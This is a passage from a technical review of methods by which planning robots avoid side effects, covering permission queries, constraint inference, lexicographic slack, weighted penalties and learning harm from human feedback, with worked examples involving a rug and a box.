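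The simple rule does less well when a safe plan is unlikely to exist. If the mat has a 0.9 chance of being fine but the rug and the cable have only a 0.1 chance each, the rule still starts with the mat and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which also accounts for how likely a safe plan is, starts with the rug and the cable because they will probably be refused, and needs an average of 2.09.

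The main experiment used the same grid size, with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, and ran 200 trials for each setting. Both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, and the second came closer. With 14 carpets, finding the best strategy took about 41 seconds of computing per question, while the two rules took far less. In a larger test, with 40 carpets and 20 walls on a 10 by 10 grid, the robot had five seconds to draw up its lists, which could be left incomplete, and the second rule again did better than the others. The results are good evidence that the rules choose questions efficiently, but they come from small artificial worlds and give little indication of how many questions a household would put up with.

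Both papers also assume that the robot can learn nothing about other features from one answer. In a real home, an owner who refuses permission for one rug will probably refuse it for the next, and a robot that used this pattern would need to ask even fewer questions.

### Learning a ban without asking

A robot could also infer a ban from the way people behave. *Inverse constraint learning* looks for the restriction that would explain the runs of an expert whose goal is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which the system trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under its current guess at the constraint, compares the states this policy visits with the expert's, and adjusts the guess to tell the two apart. If an owner always carries the box the 14-minute way round and the policy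 takes the shortcut over the rug, the system will learn to mark the rug as forbidden.

Such methods can need many demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce the number with an active method, which generates several possible constraints that fit the demonstrations so far and uses them to guide what it learns from next. The paper presents what may be the first active method for inferring constraints over continuous states, such as positions that don't fall on a grid. Such methods may not need unsafe examples either. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns to avoid collisions from safe data alone, in tests with a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

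*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the constraint from preferences. The constraint is a budget that keeps the expected total cost of a run below a threshold, and the system has to learn both the costs and the threshold. In the running example, if each soiled rug square has a cost of 1, a threshold just above 0 amounts to a ban, while one just above 1 would let the robot take the 11-minute route.

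A learned ban is only a guess, however. The owner may walk around the rug out of habit, and a person who never has a reason to walk near the cable gives no evidence about it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also objects that many of these methods are designed to make the expert's whole run likely, without trying to uncover the constraints behind it. The learned behaviour may then keep a step of doubtful safety, because a single such step can contribute a great deal to a run's reward. A cautious design could use what the robot has learned to set the probabilities for choosing its questions, and still keep the rug locked until the owner answers.

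### Stopping or doing the least harm

The 2020 method stops when the side effect is unavoidable, so Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable where people expect a system to finish its task and reduce the harm as far as it can.

The objection is right about mild damage, but it understates the value of stopping, because the robot also reports that it can't do the job safely. The owner can then do things no planner can, such as move the sofa, roll up the rug or decide that the box can wait. So stopping is the better rule when the damage would be serious or permanent and a person can respond in reasonable time. For example, the robot should stop rather than push a heavy box over a live cable, because a damaged cable can injure someone.

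Doing the least harm is better when the damage is mild or repairable, the task matters and nobody is available to answer. If the doormat has been released but the sofa is still in the way, an owner who needs the box moved tonight would probably accept one soiled square of a washable rug. Doing the least harm is also better when stopping is itself dangerous, as when a driverless car would halt in a fast lane because every way forward breaks a rule.

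A planner that has only bans can't find the least harmful plan, because it can't compare soiling one square with soiling four. It needs a measure of the damage and some slack to find that plan.

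## How does permitted slack make a system avoid harm?

A planner that can measure damage still needs a rule for choosing between a faster plan and a less damaging one. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) provides such a rule in its model, the lexicographic Markov decision process (LMDP). An LMDP has the usual states, actions and probabilities, but it has several reward functions instead of one, ranks them by priority and gives each a slack.

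Permitted slack was tested on a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. An alert driver mainly wants to arrive quickly. With ten seconds of slack on the expected travel time, the planner may pick a slightly slower route that has more road where the car can drive itself.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein applied this model to side effects in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), giving the task first priority and allowing slack on it. They keep the system's original model and add a penalty function for the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that, because the penalty is separate from the task reward, an update about rugs can't corrupt what the model contains about pushing boxes. The system usually has to learn the penalty function first, but the examples below assume it has already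 done so.

### A budget for the whole trip

Let C(π) be the expected time of policy π, D(π) its expected damage, and C* the lowest expected time that any policy achieves. With a slack of δ, the planner has to solve this problem:

minimise D(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ C* + δ

In the room with the rug, C* is 10 minutes.

| Slack | Routes within the budget | Route chosen | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
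| 0 minutes | Direct | Direct, 10 minutes | 20 |
| 1 minute | Direct, second | Second, 11 minutes | 5 |
| 4 minutes | All three | Third, 14 minutes | 0 |

Even a slack of zero can help, because the planner then chooses the least damaging of the equally fast routes. A slack of ten minutes gives the same result as a slack of four, because at four minutes there is already no damage left to avoid.

The planner uses the permitted slack whenever that reduces damage at all, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. Here, the first extra minute avoids 15 units of damage, and the next three avoid only 5 more. Even if the second route did just 0.1 units of damage, an owner who allowed four extra minutes would get the 14-minute route.

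The budget also limits the expected time, not the time each run takes, so an owner with a train to catch would need a separate limit on the worst-case time.

### Checking one step at a time

A planner can't simply list all the policies and compare them. A grid of 15 by 15 squares with four possible moves on each has 4²²⁵ policies, a number with 136 digits. Wray and colleagues therefore apply the slack separately in each state. With two objectives, their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, works like this:

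1. Solve for the task alone. This gives Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, the expected time to the goal if the robot takes that action now and the fastest ones afterwards.
2. In each state, keep the actions whose Q(s, a) exceeds the best one's by at most η, where η = (1 − γ)δ.
3. Solve again for damage alone, using only the actions that remain.

Here γ is the discount factor: if γ is 0.95, the first minute counts as 1, the second as 0.95, the third as 0.95² and so on. The formula for η comes from the worst case, in which the robot loses the full η at every step forever. Its total loss is then η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to δ gives η = (1 − γ)δ, so with γ = 0.95 each decision may use at most a twentieth of the slack.

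This guarantees that the total loss never exceeds δ, whichever state the robot starts from. The guarantee is stronger than a budget for the planned trip because it still holds after someone bumps the robot off course. But the robot may still be unable to use its slack, as the room with the rug shows. Suppose each step takes one minute, and the three routes separate at the start and never connect. A route of n minutes then has a discounted time of 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

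| Route | Discounted time | Loss against the direct route | Slack needed under the per-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 8.62 | 0.60 | 12.0 |
| Third | 10.25 | 2.22 | 44.4 |

A slack of 2.22 is exactly enough for the third route if it is a total budget. The per-state rule, however, allows a loss of only η = 0.05 × 2.22 = 0.11 at each decision. The third route's whole loss of 2.22 falls on the first decision, so the planner discards that route. It also discards the second route and pushes the box straight over the rug, as it would with no slack. Splitting the four-minute delay over several decisions wouldn't help, because each extra minute would still add a loss of more than 0.5.

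This calculation is consistent with the guarantee of Wray and colleagues, which they call a worst-case bound. They distinguish δ, the deviation from the best overall value, from η, the deviation allowed for a single action. The difficulty arises when someone reads δ as an amount of value that the robot is free to lose. The 2022 paper defines slack as the most that a policy may lose overall, and its method for estimating the necessary slack compares complete plans from the start state. In this room, that method would return 2.22. But the paper's formal background gives the per-state rule, under which 2.22 is twenty times too small.

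Saisubramanian and colleagues did reduce damage in their experiments, which used γ = 0.95. Perhaps their planner applied the slack less strictly than the printed rule requires, or the harmless routes on their test grids were only slightly worse for the assigned task at any one step.

The per-state rule also can't reserve slack for the places where it would prevent the most harm. In the 2020 paper, a simulated car loses 1 point for a fast move and 2 for a slow one. Splashing a pedestrian carries a penalty of 10, and splashing an empty street one of 5. Suppose the route has three puddles, one with a pedestrian beside it, and the car loses one extra point each time it slows down. Ignoring the discount, a total budget of 1 lets the car slow down for the pedestrian, a budget of 2 adds one of the empty puddles, and a budget of 3 covers all three. Under the per-state rule, the loss is 1 at every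 puddle, so the car may slow down at all of them if η is at least 1, and otherwise at none.

### Why relaxing the rule is risky

Wray and colleagues write that their strong bound "can be relaxed, if desired" in practice. An engineer might therefore set η to 2.22 directly, so the planner keeps the third route.

But if the model includes standing still as an action, the rule then also lets the robot pause forever. A one-minute pause adds at most 1 to Q, so the rule allows it in every state. Neither pausing nor the third route does any damage, and a planner that breaks this tie by task time will choose the pause (8.62 against 10.25), because it calculates Q as if the robot would take the direct route straight afterwards. A minute later the robot is in the same state and pauses again, so it never delivers the box.

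The second route, which takes 11 minutes, has the same problem. It adds one minute, as much as a pause at the start, so any η large enough to allow this route also allows the robot to wait for ever. A robot that never arrives has a discounted time of 20, which is 11.97 more than the direct route's. Under the per-state rule the slack has to cover that possibility, which is why the table gives 12.0.

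### Putting a cap on the total

The alternative is to enforce the total budget itself. A constrained MDP optimises one objective while capping the expected total of each of the others. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) showed how to solve an LMDP as a series of constrained MDPs, as *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) explains. The planner first finds the shortest expected time, here 10 minutes. It then minimises damage while capping expected time at 10 + δ. If there is a third objective, such as noise, the planner also caps damage at the minimum it just found plus the slack on damage, and minimises noise.

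The linear programme for no-go zones needs little change. Where a ban sets x(s, a), the average number of times a run takes action a in state s, to zero, slack limits a sum:

minimise Σ x(s, a) d(s, a), such that Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ C* + δ

Here d is the damage each action does and c is the time it takes. The conditions that keep the robot's movements consistent are unchanged.

Pineda and colleagues also found that the per-state rule can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Miura and colleagues say this happens because the rule excludes too many actions, such as the detour around the rug.

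Their own version has no discount, so every minute counts in full. A robot that stands still forever then has an infinite cost, which no finite slack permits. They prove that a best policy that reaches the goal exists if some policy reaches the goal and every policy that might fail to reach it has an infinite cost on the first objective.

The best policy may have to make some choices at random. With a slack of two minutes, the robot in the running example could take the second route on two runs out of three and the third route on the other. Its average time would be 12 minutes and its average damage 3.3, compared with 5 if it always took the second route. An owner might find it odd that the robot soils the rug only on some days. But allowing random choices lets the linear programme find the best policy in time that grows manageably with the number of states. Finding the best policy without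 random choices is NP-hard, according to Pineda and colleagues, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations. In a search-and-rescue task, where the planner traded rescue time against fuel, small changes in η made the per-state rule's results jump, while the total budget gave finer control. In a racing task, the per-state rule's results mostly fluctuated more but were otherwise similar. On one track the rule gave up no time for the lesser objectives, but they still came out about as well as under the total budget. The gap between the two approaches can therefore be small in practice, even though it can be unlimited in theory. The comparison doesn't cover the strict rule, which sets η to (1 − γ)δ. Without a discount that value would be zero, so Miura and colleagues had to choose values of η directly.

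The total budget takes more computing because a linear programme for the whole problem includes every state. On that racetrack, the full programme took 362 seconds and covered 74,636 states, while a search that added only promising states took 23 seconds and generated 3,766 states. On 5 by 5 rescue grids, the full programme solved none of the 30 instances in any setting within an hour, while the search methods solved between 17 and 28. The search methods saved little on a track where they had to explore more than half the states.

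Someone could also set a fixed cap, such as 11 minutes, instead of allowing one minute more than the best time. This suits an owner with a deadline, but if somebody moves a sofa and the fastest route now takes 12 minutes, no plan meets the cap. With a slack of one minute, the limit would rise to 13 minutes. Thresholded lexicographic methods also set a fixed level for the more important objective and turn to the next objective once they reach it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the shortcomings of such methods in systems that learn by trial and error and proposes several fixes.

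Slack can also differ from one pair of objectives to another. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) arranges objectives in a graph and puts a slack on each link. An owner could then allow four minutes for a cleaner rug but only one minute for less noise. The LMDP is the special case in which the objectives form a single chain, and the constrained MDP is the one in which the other objectives all link directly to a single objective. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein extend slack to systems that can't observe their state fully, such as a robot that is unsure where it is.

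### Slack compared with a weighted sum

A more common way to handle two objectives is to add them up, with a weight that converts one into the other. The planner then minimises minutes + w × damage, where w is the number of minutes that the owner would give up to avoid one unit of damage:

- Direct: 10 + 20w
- Second: 11 + 5w
- Third: 14

The second route beats the direct one when 15w exceeds 1, which means w is above 1/15, or about 0.07. The third beats the second when 5w exceeds 3, which means w is above 0.6. Any weight between these values gives the second route, which takes 11 minutes.

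That is a wide range, so a rough guess would do in this room. It is harder to choose a weight that also works elsewhere. With w = 0.5, the robot accepts up to ten minutes of delay to avoid 20 units of damage. In a hall where the direct route soils 40 squares (200 units), it would accept up to 100 minutes. That delay may be reasonable to protect a large carpet, but few owners would foresee it when choosing 0.5. With a slack of one minute, the expected delay stays within a minute in every room. The weight works better when there is little damage to avoid. A robot with four minutes of slack would spend three minutes avoiding 0.1 units of damage, while a robot with w = 0.5 would not.

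A weighted sum can also rule out a route that permitted slack would allow. Suppose the second route took 13 minutes and did 10 units of damage. An owner who allowed three minutes of slack would get it. Under a weighted sum, it beats the direct route only if w is above 0.3 and the third route only if w is below 0.1, so no weight selects it. But if the robot took the direct route on a quarter of its runs and the third route on the rest, it would also average 13 minutes, with only 5 units of damage. A planner that can choose between routes at random therefore has no need for the second route. Its omission matters to owners who want the same behaviour every day.

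Wray and colleagues prove more generally that a weighted sum cannot always reproduce an LMDP's best policy. Their proof uses different orderings of the objectives in different states, with no slack. Reproducing the policy would require a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first objective in one pair of states and exactly 2/3 in another, but the sum uses the same weight in every state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* identifies a condition under which no single reward function can represent a set of preferences.

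When the planner can randomize between routes, slack and weights are more alike than these examples suggest. At a slack of two minutes, the planner mixes the second and third routes, which are the two that tie when w is 0.6. In effect, the owner states how many extra minutes are acceptable, and the planner works out the matching weight for that room.

Computing time is a weaker reason to prefer weights. On an ordinary processor, Wray and colleagues' algorithm took about 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as a weighted planner on road maps of ten American cities.

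### Penalties for impact in general

Some researchers use a weight to discourage side effects that nobody has named. They penalise the system for changing its surroundings, whatever the change, so it doesn't need a separate entry for rugs. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the system maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ, bₜ)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state sₜ has moved from a baseline state bₜ, and β is the weight. The baseline may be the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing.

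The methods differ in how they measure d. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline. If the robot soils a rug and can't clean it, every state with a clean rug is out of reach. Attainable utility, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures how much the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals has changed.

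Both methods are useful when nobody has foreseen the damage. But a measure based on change alone can also penalise welcome changes, because it doesn't account for what people want. The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of baseline and measure. β is also harder to set than w, because it converts lost reachability into minutes, and few owners have an intuition for that conversion.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a version of relative reachability with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which did best in training. The method did poorly when the system had to learn the measure of damage from feedback. With a perfect measure it did much better, and sometimes about as well as a planner that knew all the side effects in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues had to alter the method to fit their setting, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works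 as Krakovna and colleagues designed it.

These measures don't require a weight. A planner could take d as its second objective and use slack to limit the loss on the task. The owner would then set the slack in minutes instead of choosing β.

### When the harm is serious

Putting the task first is hard to defend when the harm is serious. In the running example, a slack of one minute rules out the 14-minute route, even if the second route does 5 million units of damage instead of 5, because the size of the damage doesn't affect the allowance. Under a weighted sum, even a small weight on damage would then make the robot take the detour. With slack, someone has to realise beforehand that avoiding the harm is worth four extra minutes.

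Saisubramanian and colleagues accept the point by excluding safety-critical side effects. This restriction is reasonable for rugs, and for puddles on an empty street. It fits their driving example less well, because a car that soaks a pedestrian might also startle a cyclist into traffic. The method requires someone to separate the mild effects from the dangerous ones before the planner starts, but the same action can have both kinds of effect.

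The LMDP doesn't require the task to come first. Wray and colleagues mention safety first and cost second as a natural ordering. In the running example, a planner that puts damage first would choose the 14-minute route if the slack on damage is 0, the 11-minute route if it is 5, and the direct route if it is 20. With this ordering, the owner states the acceptable damage and leaves the time open. If a sofa blocks the 14-minute route, a planner with damage first and no slack takes the 11-minute route, the least harmful one left, whereas a ban on the whole rug would leave it without a plan.

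The reversed ordering, which puts avoiding damage ahead of the task, can lead the robot to stand still, because doing nothing is often safest. Miura and colleagues' proof that the robot will reach its goal doesn't cover this case. It requires every policy that might fail to reach the goal to have an infinite cost on the *first* objective, but standing still does no damage and so has zero cost. The designer therefore has to make finishing the task a separate requirement.

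The other drawback is that any strict ordering is rigid, which Wray and colleagues also object to. A driverless car that always put the smallest reduction in risk ahead of travel time would drive very slowly even on an empty road. Allowing some slack on risk solves this, but then someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

An LMDP can hold more than two objectives, so the designer can rank avoiding injury to people first, the task second and protecting the rug third. The robot then keeps the risk of injury within a tight limit, however long that takes, and spends no more than the agreed extra minute protecting the rug. This suits a home better than grouping all side effects into one objective, because a child on the floor should take priority over a rug. The planner still needs a model that includes the child to avoid injuring them.

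### Orderings that change with the situation

The right ordering may also depend on the situation. In the original car example, travel time comes first while the driver is alert, but avoiding manual driving comes first once the driver is tired. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) extends this idea by assigning each state to a context, such as "near coral", each with its own ordering and reward functions.

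One simulated system is an underwater robot that collects chemical samples. It normally puts delivering the sample first, then avoiding damage to coral, then saving battery power. When it carries a sample near coral, avoiding damage comes first and delivery second. In eddy currents, saving battery power comes first. The coral context ranks above the eddy context, so its priorities apply where the two overlap.

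Switching between orderings can trap a robot. Suppose the owner of the rug wants speed first on the bare floor and cleanliness first on the rug. The plan for the bare floor sends the robot onto the edge of the rug, since that is the shortest way. The plan for the rug sends it back off to take the clean detour. There the first plan applies again, so the robot goes back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

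Rustagi and colleagues look for such conflicts by checking whether the combined plan has any chance of reaching the goal from every state. If it has none from some state, their algorithm keeps the plans for the more important contexts and recalculates those for the less important ones. If that fails, it also recalculates the plan for the next more important context. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each task.

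| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier LMDP, adapted to contexts | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| New method without conflict repair | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| New method with conflict repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With repair, contexts learned from demonstrations | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

They also ran five trials with a real wheeled robot in a mock warehouse. Without the repair step it didn't reach the goal.

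The perfect scores depend on someone giving the system a correct map of the contexts. When the system had to infer the map from ten demonstrations, the taxi's result fell to 62.8% and varied widely. The conflict check didn't detect this because it only flags states with no chance of reaching the goal, so a plan with even a small chance passes.

This model's definition has no slack, so a household robot that puts cleanliness first on the rug would make a forty-minute detour to spare a single square of it.

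## How does a system learn what to avoid, and how much slack does it need?

The slack examples so far gave the planner two numbers that a newly delivered robot doesn't have: how much damage each push does, and how many minutes it may lose to avoid that damage. In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues set out how a system could obtain both. Their method has three steps:

1. The system gathers feedback about which of its actions do harm, either from a person or by trying actions out.
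2. It fits a statistical model to the feedback. The model predicts a penalty for every action in every state, including those that nobody commented on.
3. It plans again, with the predicted penalties as its second objective and a slack on the first.

The last step uses the planning rule already described. If the first two go wrong, the planner will carefully avoid the wrong things.

### What each kind of feedback tells the system

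With *random queries*, the system picks a state and an action at random, such as pushing the box north from a certain square, and a person replies with the exact penalty. The system never repeats a query, so with enough answers it would learn the true penalties. But few people could give an exact penalty for a single push, and Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this method as an ideal.

A test with a physical robot somewhat supports that doubt. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot arm rested against the arm or abdomen of 11 volunteers, who could either describe what bothered them or give magnitudes. Ten preferred describing it, which also took significantly less mental effort. The volunteers were all aged 21 to 28. They were judging pressure on their own bodies, and damage to a rug may well be harder to quantify.

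*Approval* asks for less. The system again picks actions at random, but the person only approves or disapproves. An approved action gets a penalty of 0, and a disapproved one gets a fixed penalty, which the researchers set to the largest in the problem. A strict person disapproves of every harmful action, while a lenient one disapproves only of severe harm. With true penalties of 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm, the system records the following:

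| Feedback | No harm | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Strict approval | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lenient approval | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose one route crosses four squares with mild harm, for a true damage of 20, and the only other route crosses three squares with severe harm, for a true damage of 30. A system that learns from strict approval counts 40 for the first route and 30 for the second, so it picks the second, which is worse. A system that learns from lenient approval counts 0 and 30 and picks the first, but it has no reason to keep off a rug that suffers only mild harm. People may also find it hard to judge a single push without seeing where the robot is heading.

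With *corrections*, the robot carries out its original plan while a person watches. When the person sees a harmful action, they stop the robot and choose a different action. The system records the chosen action as harmless and every other action in that state as harmful. If the robot is about to push the box forward onto the rug and the owner sends it left, the system also records right and backward as harmful, although neither would have touched the rug. If every action does harm, the person picks the least harmful one, and the system records it as harmless.

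Learning from corrections also requires someone to watch the whole time. The system counts any action the person doesn't correct as harmless, so if the owner looks away during a harmful push, the robot learns that the push is fine. The 2022 method assumes that this doesn't happen. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) used a more realistic setup, in which 60 people supervised a robot arm putting coloured shapes into matching holes and decided for themselves when and how to interrupt.

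For *demonstrations*, the person performs the whole task a few times. The system compares each run with its own plan and, where the two differ, records its own action as harmful. This is easier for the person than constant supervision, but it can leave out what the system needs to learn. Suppose the rug's owner demonstrates the 14-minute route. This route differs from the robot's plan at the start, on bare floor, and never touches the rug. The system therefore records a push on bare floor as harmful and learns nothing about pushing a box across a rug. The planner also can't use the demonstrated route if it takes longer than the slack allows.

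The last source is *exploration*, which doesn't require anyone to answer questions. The system sometimes takes a random action instead of following its plan, and it receives a penalty whenever it does harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues tried three versions, which acted randomly 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. A robot exploring a real home would have to soil the rug to learn about that harm, and exploring on a real road could be dangerous, so they let the system explore in a simulator. But a designer has to put the penalties into the simulator beforehand, and may get them wrong.

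### From scattered answers to a rule about rugs

Nobody can comment on every push in a room, so the system has to generalise. It uses a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the examples by their features. The researchers chose the forest's settings by three-fold cross-validation, training it on two thirds of the data, measuring its error on the remaining third, and repeating this so that each third was used once for testing.

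The features matter more than the choice of model. In the box-pushing task, the forest uses only two features, which are whether the robot is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on. Because the forest doesn't use the robot's position, after several answers about one rug it predicts the same penalty for any other rug of that kind, including one the owner buys next year. A no-go zone around the first rug wouldn't protect the new one.

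With three kinds of surface, the two features have only six combinations, so in principle six exact answers, one for each, would be enough. Random questions are wasteful because so many of them are about bare floor.

The model can't predict a harm that its examples never included. If the new route leads over a cable, and none of the feedback covered cables, the planner will treat the cable as harmless. A careful owner would watch the robot again after it has replanned.

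### Calculating the slack

Once the system can tell which actions do harm, it can work out the smallest slack that would avoid all of it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the best plan for the task alone and note its expected reward from the start, V*.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
3. Find the best plan among the actions that remain and note its expected reward, V̂*.
4. Return the difference, δ = |V* − V̂*|. If no plan remains, return infinity.

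In the room with the rug, the best plan takes 10 minutes. With every push across the rug disabled, the best remaining plan takes 14, so the slack is 4 minutes. A complete ban on the rug would also add 4 minutes, because a planner given a no-go zone carries out the same second and third steps.

Four minutes is the minimum because, with any less slack, every permitted plan would be faster than the fastest harmless one and so would include a harmful action. With exactly 4 minutes, the fastest harmless plan is permitted, provided that the planner applies the slack to the trip as a whole.

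The driving task works the same way, except that the car avoids splashing by slowing down instead of making a detour. Each slow move adds one point. A trip of 20 moves with three puddles totals 20 points at full speed and 23 if the car slows at each puddle, so the car needs a slack of 3 points, or 15% of the original total.

The estimate applies to only one starting point. If the box starts in another corner of the room, the system might need no slack, or ten minutes of it. The estimate also depends on knowing which actions do harm. If the system learned from a lenient owner, it wouldn't disable the pushes across a mildly vulnerable rug and would return a slack of 0. If it learned from corrections, it might also disable harmless pushes and return a slack that is too large, or even infinite.

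If the system returns infinity, it can't complete the task without doing some harm, for instance because a sofa blocks the 14-minute route. A person must then choose the slack. A person must also choose it if the system returns a finite number that the user won't accept. For example, many owners might not accept a robot that takes 40% longer.

The planner could give such an owner more useful information than "infinity" by solving the task once, minimizing damage first and time second. With the sofa in the way, this produces the 11-minute route, so the owner would know that one minute of slack reduces damage as far as slack can in that room.

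### The 2022 experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on simulated box-pushing and driving. Each task had five versions on a 15 by 15 grid, with different starting points and different places where harm could occur. Results were averaged over 100 trials. Mild harm carried a penalty of 5 and severe harm a penalty of 10. An "oracle" that always answered correctly stood in for the person giving feedback, with a limit of 7,000 queries. The researchers compared the method with a planner that knew all the penalties from the start and another that never learned any.

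| Source of feedback | Harm avoidable | Harm unavoidable (box-pushing only) |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Much less harm after 500 queries | Similar |
| Strict approval | Much less harm after 500 queries | Worse, because it can't distinguish mild from severe harm |
| Lenient approval | Weaker, because it misses mild harm | Similar |
| Corrections | Effective with few samples | Similar |
| Demonstrations | More of them didn't always help, but better than no feedback | As good as the other methods |
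| Exploration | Effective after a reasonable number of runs | As good as random queries |

Corrections come out well because each one tells the system what to do in a place that its plan actually visits. Random questions cover the grid more evenly, which makes them a fair sample, but many are about squares that the robot will never cross. Demonstrations may have caught up in the unavoidable case because a person who has no clean route must also cross harmful squares, and so gives the system examples of them. (That is a guess; the paper doesn't explain the improvement.)

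Exploration covered the narrowest part of the grid, mostly the area around the original plan. This was usually enough, because the robot must cross much of that area to complete its task. The three versions therefore performed similarly, even though one took random actions nine times as often as another.

At ten seconds each, answering 7,000 questions about a rug would take more than 19 hours. Even 500 would take 83 minutes, which is a long time for someone who could roll up the rug in one minute. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same conflict in research on robots that work with people. More feedback helps training but takes more effort from the person, so researchers try to make robots learn from as little feedback as possible.

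The weighted-sum baseline, the adapted version of relative reachability, still did poorly with more answers. It measured harm with a model trained on random queries, but the slack planner did well with that kind of feedback, so the quality of the answers can't explain the whole gap. In these tests, at least, the baseline seems to have been more sensitive to errors in what the system had learned. Its better results with a perfect measure of harm also suggest this.

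The researchers also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimated minimum, with 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 runs for exploration. More slack tended to reduce harm and hardly changed the cost of the task. The estimated minimum slack for a harmless plan on these grids was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. The researchers therefore used 15% as the slack where harm was unavoidable and the algorithm returned infinity.

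The room with the rug is a harder case, because its harmless route takes 40% longer. Testing slack from 40% to 100% of the 4-minute estimate would also show very little there. At 40%, the slack is 1.6 minutes, which is already enough for the 11-minute route. Unless the planner alternates between routes, nothing further changes until the slack reaches the full 4 minutes. The largest improvement comes at 25% of the estimate, below the range that the researchers tested.

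### When the system can't perceive the rug or the puddle

All these results assume that the system's description of a state includes whatever causes the harm. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed surface type from the box-pushing model, and puddles and pedestrians from the driving model, the system became worse in both tasks at learning about harm and avoiding it.

More feedback wouldn't help a robot that can't detect the rug. Suppose the rug covers a fifth of the floor and each push across it does 5 units of damage. The robot receives a penalty of 5 for some pushes and 0 for others, but it can't tell them apart, so the best it can do is predict the average of 1 unit for every push anywhere. If each push takes a minute, it will predict 10 units of damage on the direct route, 11 on the second and 14 on the third. The direct route over the rug is then both the fastest and the one with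 the least predicted damage. Asking more questions would only make the average more precise.

The car has a different problem if it can detect its speed but not puddles. It learns that fast moves sometimes do harm and slow ones never do, so it slows down as often as its slack permits, on dry road as well as wet. On the trip of 20 moves with three puddles, a slack of 3 lets it slow down three times. If it chooses where to slow down without regard to puddles, it will slow down for an average of 0.45 puddles per trip.

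The designer could add a sensor, or let the model use the robot's position as a feature. Using position, the robot could learn that pushes do harm in a certain part of the living room, even though it can't tell rug from floor. But what it learned would apply only to that rug, and only until somebody moved it.

### Tests since 2022

Because each kind of feedback has its own weakness, a system might do better to combine them. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the system choose both where to ask and in what form. It first groups states with similar features, then asks more questions in the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. This avoids much of the waste of random questions. It gives each form of feedback f a score and uses the form with the highest:

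score(f) = ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / (n + ε))

Here ψ is the probability that the person will answer in that form, C is the effort it takes them, and V is the mismatch between the feedback and what the system has learned from it. The second term makes the system more likely to choose forms it has seldom received: t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the person has given that form, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

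In simulations, corrections again needed the fewest answers. Approval needed more but improved considerably when combined with corrections. The order also mattered. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the task was to push a box, but after corrections when the task was to avoid breaking vases. It would be hard to know the right order beforehand, which is a reason to let the system choose as it goes along.

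Anand and Saisubramanian used a weighted sum with equal weights in place of slack, so nothing limited the loss on the task. Their figures show the average cost of completing it:

| Task | Original plan | Plan with full knowledge of harm | Plan after adaptive feedback | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 36% |
| Avoiding vases | 36.0 | 54.5 | 63.0 | 75% |
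| Pushing a box | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 16% |

They conclude that the method reduces harm "without affecting the task performance substantially". That is fair for the box but hard to accept for the vases, where the cost rose by three quarters and exceeded even that of the planner with full knowledge. A slack of 15% would have ruled out such a plan, but the system would then have broken more vases.

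Harm can also arise only when several systems act at once. In the example that Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give, one warehouse robot with a large shelf is no trouble, but several in a narrow corridor shut people out. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty R and divides it among the robots, according to how much each could have done to reduce it:

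bᵢ = ½ (R_max + R − Rᵢ), and robot i's share = R × bᵢ / Σb

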